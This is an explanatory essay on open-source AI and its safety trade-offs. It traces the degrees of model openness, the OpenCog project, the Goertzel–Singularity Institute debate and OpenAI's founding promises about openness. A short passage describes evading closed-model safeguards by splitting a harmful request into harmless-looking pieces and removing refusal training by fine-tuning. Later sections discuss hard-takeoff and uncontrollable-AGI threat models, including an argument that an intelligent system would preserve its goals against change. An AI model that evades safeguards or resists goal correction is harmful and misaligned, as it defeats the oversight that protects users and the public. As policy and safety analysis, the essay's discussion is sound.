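# Open-source AI and its safety trade-offs: OpenCog, OpenAI's founding mission and the case for releasing models

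## What is released when an AI model is opened

Open-source artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that its developer releases for anyone to use, study, change and share. The term comes from software, where it refers specifically to publishing a program's source code under a licence that lets anyone do these things. AI developers use the term more loosely. Most AI systems called open source are released with only some of their parts, and which parts are released determines what outsiders can do with the system and what control the developer keeps.

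People who build and study AI disagree about whether releasing it openly makes the world safer. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, collected statements from both sides. The AI researcher Yann LeCun called the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming", while the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued that for some highly capable models the risks of release could outweigh the benefits. In CSET's view, the two sides often start from different priorities, and many of the effects they argue about are hard to measure.

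### The parts of a model

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers. Its developer designs an architecture, the plan of the calculation that turns an input into an output, and then trains it with a program that repeatedly runs examples through the calculation and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The final numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and a program for running the model (the inference code) can run it on their own computers, examine its internal calculations and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, an expense that someone who downloads the weights avoids.

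It is hard to tell from the weights alone how a model was trained. Outsiders also need the training code, the software that prepared the data and ran the training. With this code, the data and enough computing power, another team can repeat the process or change a step in it. Researchers can also search the training data for the likely source of a biased answer, or check whether it contains the questions in a published test.

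Documentation includes a technical report, test results and two standard summaries. The model card sets out intended uses, risks and scores, and the data card describes the training data and how the developer gathered it. A reader who has only the documentation cannot verify most of it.

### Degrees of openness

Between total secrecy and full publication lie several stopping points. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access.

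| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through the interface | Order a customised version | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
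| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (AI2) |

A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through the developer's website, app or programming interface. It is still closed if customers can pay to fine-tune it, because the developer keeps the weights and can oversee or forbid the changes. A model becomes open-weight once anyone can download its weights, regardless of what else the developer publishes.

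The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that approves open-source software licences, defines "open-source AI" more strictly. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

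The rule on data drew the most debate during drafting. A developer must share whatever data it lawfully can, explain where to find or buy data that others hold, and describe in detail what it cannot pass on, such as patient records. Some critics want developers to release all the data because they believe anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. The critics still have a point about auditing, since an outsider cannot check a description against private data.

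The Initiative's definition contains no safety conditions. It requires that a model be available for use "for any purpose", so a model whose licence forbids harmful uses does not qualify as open source.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has a scheme for grading how open a model is. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 components of a model into three cumulative classes. An "Open Model" comes with the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, which is enough for others to use it and build on it. "Open Tooling" adds the test data and the code for training, running and testing the model, so that outsiders can check the developer's claims about performance. "Open Science" adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training. A release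 qualifies for a class only if every required component, apart from the datasets, has an open licence.

The two standards sometimes give different results. If a company releases a model's weights and good documentation under permissive licences but withholds the training code, the model qualifies as an Open Model under the Foundation's scheme but doesn't meet the Initiative's definition. A model trained on confidential medical records can meet the Initiative's definition but cannot reach the Foundation's Open Science class.

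Most models that people call open source don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition and are only open-weight. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have passed under a different licence.

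Part of the explanation is legal, since laws that permit a developer to train on certain data often limit its right to share that data. Another part is commercial. White and colleagues describe licences that forbid customers to train other models on a model's outputs, or that oblige them to negotiate a new licence once some condition is met. They also blame confusion, since open-source licences cover software code and weights are a form of data. They use an existing term, "openwashing", for the practice of advertising such restricted releases as open source. OpenAI is more careful in describing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone may use under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It calls them "open-weight" and notes that some of the surrounding tools may remain proprietary.

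The weights alone are enough to run a model and to retrain it for harmful ends. They also allow some valuable research, such as studying how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. But outsiders also need the training data and code to reproduce the training or trace a flaw to its origin. A developer that releases only the weights therefore gives up nearly all of its control over the model while providing only part of the transparency that supporters of openness hope for.

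### One harmful request, in two settings

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a program for stealing passwords. On a closed service, the user needs an account, and the request goes to computers the provider controls. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company trains its model, Claude, to decline such requests. Separate AI models called classifiers also check the conversation as it happens, each for a particular kind of harm. If one detects an attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a further layer of classifiers for two of the company's models. These monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

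A patient user might split the job into harmless-looking pieces and get each one past these checks. Both companies therefore look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic, for example, summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse that no single message would reveal. It can then warn the user or close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures indicate the scale of enforcement but are a poor measure of harm prevented, because the company also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions.

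Closed services have safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get around them at a high rate. These safeguards also inconvenience honest customers, as OpenAI concedes about the stricter cybersecurity controls on GPT-5.6.

Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer. The developer has no account to close. The request never reaches the developer's machines, so no classifier checks it unless the user installs one, and the developer has no log to search for patterns of misuse. The only safeguard left from the closed service is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can undo. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says that once the weights are released, determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke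 access. Businesses that want the hosted service's protections may have to rebuild them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go through the losses in more detail. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. After release, a developer can no longer:

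- decide who has access to the model;
- monitor what people do with it, or detect patterns of abuse;
- trace a harmful use back to its source;
- correct a flaw in every copy at once;
- withdraw the model;
- ensure that the text, images or audio it produces carry a watermark or other label.

Developers' inability to correct flaws in released copies also affects well-meaning users. A business that builds a product on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

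Some practical barriers to misuse remain. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Other users rely on hosting companies, which can filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does, though a customer turned away by one host can try another. Many lawful users also want the privacy of running a model on their own machines. A hospital or law firm, for example, can do this without sending confidential records to anyone.

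### Release cannot be undone

A developer that keeps its weights private can publish them later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and at first sold access by subscription. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company planned to release the full weights by 27 July. The weights have since become public.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Open-weight models come with "no undo button", according to *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Hugging Face and GitHub, which host models for download, can remove a model from their sites. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

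The developer of a closed model can cut off access to it after release. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an alleged method of bypassing their security features. Anthropic complied the same day by suspending the models for all users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). No developer could carry out such an order for weights already on private computers. But the suspension also cut off every law-abiding customer, a risk that people who run a downloaded model do not face.

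Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked, and a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model just as a downloader can from an open one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common index of test scores and found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model is also Chinese. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first. Developers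 may also have stronger models that they have not released.

With the gap this small, developers who publish weights may be releasing systems close to the most capable in existence. The debate over doing so turns on three questions, and a single release may look good on one and bad on another. The first, about misuse, is how much harm people can do with downloaded weights that they could not have done with a closed model or with no AI at all. The second, about oversight, is whether outsiders who can examine a model find and fix more dangers than its developer could have caught by monitoring its use. The third, about competition, is whether sharing keeps control of AI out of the hands of a few companies and governments, or helps more developers join a race that leaves each of them less time for safety.

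## OpenCog and the early case for open AGI

OpenCog is an open-source software project started in 2008 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who designed most of it, wanted to develop AGI in public, as programmers had developed the Linux operating system. He and a few others argued that this would be safer than leaving the work to a secretive group, though it would be years before anyone had a system capable enough to test that claim.

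### An AGI design in the open

OpenCog started from code that Goertzel's company, Novamente, had written for its proprietary AI program. Its founding sponsors were Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AGI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute began paying one full-time and one part-time programmer in January 2008, and Google paid eleven students to contribute that summer, according to *The Open Cognition Project*, an early OpenCog home page. The project's long-term goal was to speed up the arrival of "beneficial AGI", and its founders counted tools for AGI safety as part of that work.

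The founders announced that they would use the GNU General Public License (GPL), and the project has since used the stricter GNU Affero General Public License. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a changed version of the code to share its source code too. The Affero version extends this requirement to anyone who offers a changed version as an online service. Neither licence requires anyone to publish changes that they use only in private, so a group could develop OpenCog's code in secret without breaking the terms.

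The project had two layers. The OpenCog Framework was a set of general tools for AI researchers, and OpenCog Prime, later called CogPrime, was Goertzel's plan for assembling such tools into a complete mind. According to *CogPrime Overview*, a long description of the plan, the aim was to build a program with the same general kind of intelligence as a human.

The plan combines several AI methods and gives them one shared memory, the AtomSpace. This is a network of small pieces of knowledge called atoms. One atom might stand for "ball", another for "toy" and a third for the statement that balls are toys. A statement can carry numbers that show how probable it is and how much evidence supports it. The main components read atoms from this memory and write their results back into it:

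- Probabilistic Logic Networks, the reasoning engine, draws new conclusions from stored statements and calculates how probable they are.
- MOSES, the program-learning component, generates many short programs, scores them on a task and makes variations of the best ones.
- ECAN, the attention component, distributes a limited supply of "importance" among the atoms, much as an economy distributes money, so that the other components spend their computing time on what matters at the moment.

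Suppose OpenCog controls a virtual dog whose goal is to earn its owner's praise. The AtomSpace contains the information that nine balls in ten are toys, and that the owner praises the dog for bringing 80% of toys but only 5% of other objects. The reasoning engine can combine these figures to estimate the chance that bringing a ball will earn praise:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

The first product covers the balls that are toys and the second covers the rest. The calculation assumes that the owner cares only whether an object is a toy. If the dog had seen few balls, the engine would give the answer a low confidence. MOSES could then search for a short program that earns praise most often, such as walking to the ball, picking it up and carrying it to the owner. ECAN would keep both components from wasting processing time on the trees and the clouds. Once the successful program was in the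 AtomSpace, the reasoning engine could infer whether it might also work for sticks. Goertzel hoped that methods with different weaknesses would support one another in this way until the whole system showed general intelligence.

The project never had the staff to finish the plan. In a 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel expected to have money for a handful of full-time workers over the next two years. In January 2012 he told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, that the design was "maybe 50% implemented", in an exchange they published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). By 2021 the programmers had moved the most useful parts into separate projects. In a notice on the original code, OpenCog now calls it obsolete and warns that some of it will not compile.

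People have applied parts of the system to robots, finance, genomics, risk prediction based on clinicians' notes, and a virtual dog that plays fetch. The AtomSpace and its surrounding software were still active and supported as of 2024, according to OpenCog's GitHub page.

Goertzel's group has since turned to a successor, Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a system that would reach human-level AGI by both learning on its own and being taught by people. The paper also predicted that human-level AGI would not come from large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, or from systems centred on them. Systems centred on language models have since become the most capable AI, and no Hyperon system is among the leaders.

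OpenCog therefore left behind working tools and a body of arguments, but no AGI. It also provides little evidence about whether openness is safe, because nobody could do much harm with the code. The lack of any known disaster doesn't suggest that publishing a more powerful system would be safe.

### Designers as humanity's agents

The OpenCog paper appeared in 2008 at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference also included a short paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison in favour of open development, and *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals.

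Hibbard begins *Open Source AI* by noting that modern societies let experts make decisions for other people, as politicians do for voters and company managers do for shareholders. These experts can serve their own interests at the expense of the people they represent. The usual protection is to make their decisions visible.

Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so Hibbard concludes that the people who design and pay for it act as agents of all humanity, whether or not they want the role. They would be intensely tempted to abuse it, because a small group with such a system could take dictatorial control over everyone else. He wants law and public opinion to recognise the designers' responsibility, and he regards an open-source design as part of the transparency that follows from that responsibility.

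This is a good argument for letting someone outside the project inspect the design, but a weaker one for letting everyone copy it. An independent inspectorate could in principle examine an AI without its source code being published. Publishing the code allows both inspection and copying, and Hibbard does not consider them separately.

Hibbard had another reason for wanting many readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, hoped to design an AI with a mathematical proof that it would remain friendly to humans as it changed itself. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible. He argued that to prove a machine will keep its intentions, one must prove that it can carry them out in the physical world, and nobody can prove that. He thought the next best protection was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof existed, he argued, it might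 contain mistakes that open publication would expose, and outsiders could check whether the program met the proof's conditions.

Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AI. He argued that benign and competent people must build theirs faster and use it to stop the others. He expected democratic governments to lead this effort if an informed public pushed them to act for everyone's benefit, because these governments controlled more technological resources than any other institution.

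An obvious objection is that humanity has arguably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. Hibbard replies that leaders who control such weapons have reason not to use them, because the destruction would reduce their own wealth and legitimacy. Leaders who control a powerful AI, he argues, could use it selfishly to grow stronger and to stop anyone else from developing one. This difference makes secrecy more dangerous for AI than for weapons when the threat comes from those in power. But the difference does not remove the danger from a small group that wants destruction, and keeping such a group from learning how to build a weapon is one of the main reasons for secrecy.

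The paper's only evidence comes from Hibbard's career. In 1989 he released Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source. The harms he had feared never occurred, and Vis5D's users were generous with their help, while users of a proprietary system in his department distrusted one another. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it also concerns software that was of very little use to a malicious user.

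### The 2012 argument for an open project

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, the part-time programmer whom the Singularity Institute had paid in 2008, developed the case further in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They give four reasons for believing that open development is probably safer, but do not claim to prove it.

They strongly distrust "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, however good their members' intentions. Open development instead draws on the knowledge and judgement of people around the world. They share Hibbard's worry about corruption, but their objection also applies to honest groups, which can be wrong about what other people want.

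Their next reason is Linus's law, a saying from open-source programming named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The programmer Eric Raymond worded it as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people examine a program, somebody will find each fault easy to see. Goertzel and Pitt add that closed projects struggle to attract as much criticism, and that outside theorists cannot find specific flaws in a design they are not allowed to see. The paper contains no measurements of whether many readers do in fact find the serious faults.

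They also doubt that secrecy works. Someone may corrupt the leaders of a closed group, an outside power may seize its work by force, or a member may defect for money, for power or because of a quarrel. They argue that no group can credibly claim to be immune. But a secret that might leak still offers more protection against outsiders than a published design, which any hostile group can obtain from the first day. The argument is more persuasive as a warning against relying on secrecy alone than as a case for publishing.

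The last reason addresses the fear that terrorists might copy an open project. Many terrorist groups already exist, yet they make little use of public knowledge about many dangerous technologies. Goertzel and Pitt suggest a sociological explanation, which is that people who join such groups can seldom turn advanced published science into working machines. They admit that they cannot estimate how strong this effect is, or how safe the world already is with so much technical knowledge on the internet.

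That admission applies to their whole case. They describe the benefits of collective intelligence and the danger that a malicious group will take the code, but write that "balancing these factors against each other rigorously is impossible" because too much depends on assumptions that nobody can check. They don't think either open or closed development is a cure-all.

They saw little prospect that governments would settle the matter by stopping AGI altogether. Before some breakthrough made human-level AGI look near, officials could not separate dangerous research from useful everyday AI. After such an "AGI Sputnik moment", the benefits would look so large that some countries would continue whatever the others agreed. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, what remains is to improve the odds that it treats people well. Goertzel and Pitt make nine proposals for doing so, which fall into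 four groups:

- On the system's design, they propose giving an AGI several ways to understand ethics, including remembered cases, empathy, habit and explicit reasoning, and a stable hierarchy of goals.
- On its upbringing, they want people to teach it ethics in stages, much as they would teach a child, and to stay closely involved when it begins to improve its own code.
- On its place in society, they suggest linking it to the internet and to large numbers of people, building online tools that help opponents agree on the values it should follow, and creating a community of AGIs that can correct one another.
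- On timing, they recommend developing ethical theory alongside the software, and starting serious work on AGI sooner rather than later.

Goertzel and Pitt note that some of these proposals rely on open development, but they do not say for each one whether it does. A closed company could carry out the proposals on design and upbringing, and it could ask the public which values its system should have without publishing any code. Openness matters more for a community of AGIs if the aim is for independent people to run its members, as Goertzel and Pitt imagine volunteers doing with copies of OpenCog. It also matters for developing theory alongside software, because outside theorists need to see what the programmers are building.

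Goertzel and Pitt advised starting early because computers and programming tools improve every year, so the same ideas would produce AGI more slowly in 2012 than in 2022 or 2032. They wanted the work to happen while it was still slow enough for ethics to keep up. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AGI, one reader thought its approach might succeed if progress was gradual. The reader expected it to fail if an AGI improved itself very suddenly, or if there was already so much spare computing power that the first AGI could expand at once. Another reader pointed out that the advice to start early suited Goertzel's interests.

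An open project also has little control over its timing. Goertzel and Pitt describe a scenario in which one team uses OpenCog to build an "AGI Nanny", a system powerful enough to hold back dangerous technology until people understand it better. A second team uses the same code to rush to build an AGI that improves itself without limit. Both teams are entitled to use the code, and the paper offers no way for the careful team to slow the hasty one.

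### The dispute with the Singularity Institute

By then OpenCog had lost its first non-profit sponsor, the Singularity Institute, which withdrew its support after a change of leadership. Goertzel and Pitt reported in 2012 that the Institute had come to prefer closed development. The disagreement was also about safety. Many people around the Institute believed that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. Some of them wrote to Goertzel to say they hoped OpenCog would fail.

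Goertzel called this belief the "Scary Idea" and replied to it in an October 2010 essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. He could not find a full argument for the idea in the Singularity Institute's writings, so he put one together from its members' statements. The table lists the argument's premises and his replies, including a reply he added in the 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser.

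| Premise | Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. | This is plausible, but nobody plans to build a random mind. Developers would give an AGI friendly goals and a roughly human-like design, and then raise it with care. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably robust. |
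| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so quickly that people cannot stop it (a "hard takeoff"). | This is possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human. The path to that level will be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably safe design will probably produce a system with no regard for people's right to exist. | Nobody knows. The odds depend on features of AGI that researchers will discover by experimenting with early systems. |

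Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted all the premises. One reader on LessWrong objected to his point about values. The main problem, the reader argued, was putting human values into a machine in the first place, not keeping good values from drifting, and most AGI programmers underestimated how hard that was. Examples of human values surviving change do not answer this objection. Goertzel's better answer is that people learn values largely through experience, so an AGI should learn them by living among people. Nobody could test on OpenCog whether a machine taught this way would acquire the values themselves or only the behaviour that pleased its teachers.

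In late 2008 the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky were already debating online, at length, whether a generally intelligent AI could increase its own abilities very quickly. The answer matters a great deal for openness, because if the first AGI to pass some threshold could outgrow all the others within days, the care taken by everyone else would make no difference.

On that assumption, publishing an AGI's code is dangerous even if many helpful people read it, because anyone who can check the code can also run it. A team that keeps the code private decides when the safety measures are good enough. Once the code is public, every group with enough computing power makes that decision separately, and the least patient group runs the system first. That group could also change the system's goals to suit itself.

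Supporters of openness can reply that sharing prevents any one group from getting far ahead and gives everyone else the means to defend themselves. This works only if no AGI improves too quickly for the others to react and no group gains a decisive lead by adding secret improvements to the shared code. Rival AGIs must also keep one another in check at every stage of their development, and careful developers must not fall behind those who cut corners.

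Goertzel thought that waiting for a provably safe design was hopeless. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. He also suspected that any intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought halting work would lead to deaths, because AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He proposed building simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and studying how they behaved. People could then decide together, with better knowledge, whether to continue, pause or build a system to hold the others back.

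He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction than about a hard takeoff. But openness increases that danger, because such people can obtain a published system more easily than a closed one. To defend openness, he had to rely on the claims that closed systems leak and that dangerous people seldom have the skill to use what they find.

In 2012, Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the Singularity Institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one, or to defend whatever he still believed after trying. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he and Goertzel went on to discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. For example, a superintelligence's only goal might be to calculate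 the digits of pi.

Goertzel thought that what was possible in principle mattered little. In practice, he said, intelligence and goals influence each other, and a superintelligence would probably drift away from a goal as stupid as that one. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system would have reason to preserve its goal, since abandoning it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. A reader added that some humans happily devote their lives to pi. Goertzel's position is weak because he offered no mechanism that would push a machine towards goals that people find sensible.

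At the end of the exchange, he acknowledged that he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could only argue that this was plausible. He thought the Institute also had strong fears and much weaker arguments for them. He noticed that society often lets people start a project on a rough intuition, while stopping someone else's project takes either an extremely strong argument or a public panic. Similarly, a single confident developer can publish a system, while people who think the developer is mistaken need the power to intervene beforehand.

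### A design to build, and time to respond

The arguments from OpenCog's period assume that developers share a design that other people must still turn into a working system. OpenCog offered a plan and unfinished code. Anyone who wanted to misuse it as an AGI would have had to complete a design that its own programmers could not, and then teach the result about the world, because by Goertzel's description it would begin as a "childlike mind."

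Goertzel and Pitt's observation about terrorists depends on the difficulty of turning published knowledge into a working machine. Open model weights remove much of that difficulty. Running the largest models still takes money and skill, but a group no longer needs to be able to build an advanced AI to use one.

Linus's law also applies better to a shared design than to shared model weights. Programmers can read source code, and people can look up much of the knowledge in an AtomSpace as separate statements. A modern model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, so outsiders cannot find errors by reading them as they would with a program.

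The early advocates also assumed that progress would be gradual. Hibbard expected people to get to know limited AI through household robots and software they could talk to, and then to begin a serious political debate. He thought years or decades might pass between the arrival of human-level AI and a sudden rise in intelligence, because an artificial brain would need time to learn through contact with the world. In that time, reviewers could find flaws, governments could respond and well-meaning developers could stay ahead of malicious ones.

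Some of this has happened. People have spent years with chatbots that are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and AI has become a major political subject. But the need to learn no longer slows the spread of a system, as Hibbard supposed it would. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with the weights can copy them, along with everything the model has learned, in the time a download takes.

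Democratic governments did not take the lead with an open design either. Private companies built the strongest models and have kept most of them closed. One of those companies is OpenAI. In its early days, Goertzel recommended it on a web page about open AI, but warned that it had not committed to staying open in the long term.

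## OpenAI's founding promise and its retreat from open release

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would share its work publicly. It now sells access to closed models, though it has also released some open-weight ones. Musk later sued the company, and the dispute made many of the founders' private emails public, so readers can compare them with the founders' public statements about openness.

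### Altman's case for a new laboratory

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, compiled by a user of the LessWrong forum, includes an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

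Goertzel and Pitt had also believed that nobody would stop AGI, and concluded that it should be developed in the open. Altman's argument leads toward secrecy instead, because a laboratory that wants to finish before Google has a reason to hide its best ideas from Google. The original Manhattan Project was secret.

In June Altman added that the first general AI should serve "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held the technology seemed safest to him. This view concerned who should be able to use the finished system, and he proposed only an ongoing conversation about how much of its workings to open-source and how much to keep back. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. So the founders were planning for exceptions to openness before they announced the laboratory.

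### Three promises

In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". These are three separate commitments, which the founders expressed with different degrees of firmness, though people often merge them into a single promise of openness.

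| Promise | Wording in the founding documents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | "not organized for the private gain of any person" | None stated |
| Published research | "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit" | Only "when applicable" |
| Widely shared benefit | The technology "will benefit the public" | No method specified |

The wording in the table comes from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which it later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. The certificate's clause on open source is the weakest of the three because it leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion, requiring it only to "seek" to open-source technology "when applicable".

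OpenAI was less guarded in its 2016 application for tax exemption, where it wrote that it would regularly share its software under open-source licences and make its research freely available. It also had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with businesses, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story. These were statements of intention, and a lawyer quoted in the story said that a non-profit may change its plans if it reports the change, which OpenAI did.

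Any of the three promises can fail while the others hold. A non-profit can keep its research secret. A for-profit company can publish model weights, as Meta has done. A developer can spread the benefits of a closed model by letting people use it for free.

### Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his site Slate Star Codex. He was responding to an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs, held by many people, would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority does now.

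Alexander was more worried about an AI that nobody could control. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise equal. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good enough of a lead to finish testing. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can use it at once and that lead disappears.

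The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, the very rapid rise in an AI's abilities that Goertzel and the Singularity Institute had already debated. Alexander defended this assumption with an analogy from evolution. He estimated that our ancestors took tens of millions of years to get from the intelligence of a cow to using spears, but only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had found a few basic principles, most of the remaining progress would come from extra computing power. The second assumption is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, since otherwise Dr. Good would not need a lead.

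Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in a world where progress was slow and AI was easy to control. Even there he doubted that it was worth the risk, because a government could regulate or break up a company that monopolised AI. Only an AI that gained power too quickly for the government to react could escape such intervention, and in that case he thought giving the research away would be reckless. He did not address some cases in between, such as a company accumulating influence slowly and lawfully, or the government itself abusing AI.

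Hibbard, whose 2008 paper had called for open designs, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need very large-scale computing, in which case Dr. Amoral could not simply download the plans and run them at home. Fewer people would then be able to misuse a published design, but they would still include the well-funded rivals Alexander had in mind, who were already racing to build it.

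So far AI has advanced through a long series of models from several companies, and no system has left all the others behind within days. That is some evidence against a hard takeoff, but it is limited because Alexander was concerned with what happens around and above human level. His point about lost leads can also matter in a slower race, and researchers have since built formal models of such races.

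### Sutskever's answer

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour without disputing the essay's reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

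His solution was for OpenAI to "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The position is coherent, because publishing weak systems gives little help to a careless developer, and a laboratory can stop publishing in time if abilities rise gradually. But the laboratory has to recognise when it is getting close to dangerous abilities, and to judge this while its competitors, its staff and eventually its investors all have a stake in the answer.

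Sutskever's view is compatible with the wording of the launch announcement, which said that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish but did not promise that it would release a finished AGI or keep publishing for ever. But OpenAI had not warned anyone that it expected to become more secretive as its work grew more important. Altman's remarks in the Levy interview are much harder to reconcile with the email. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Within a month, Sutskever proposed sharing less at that stage.

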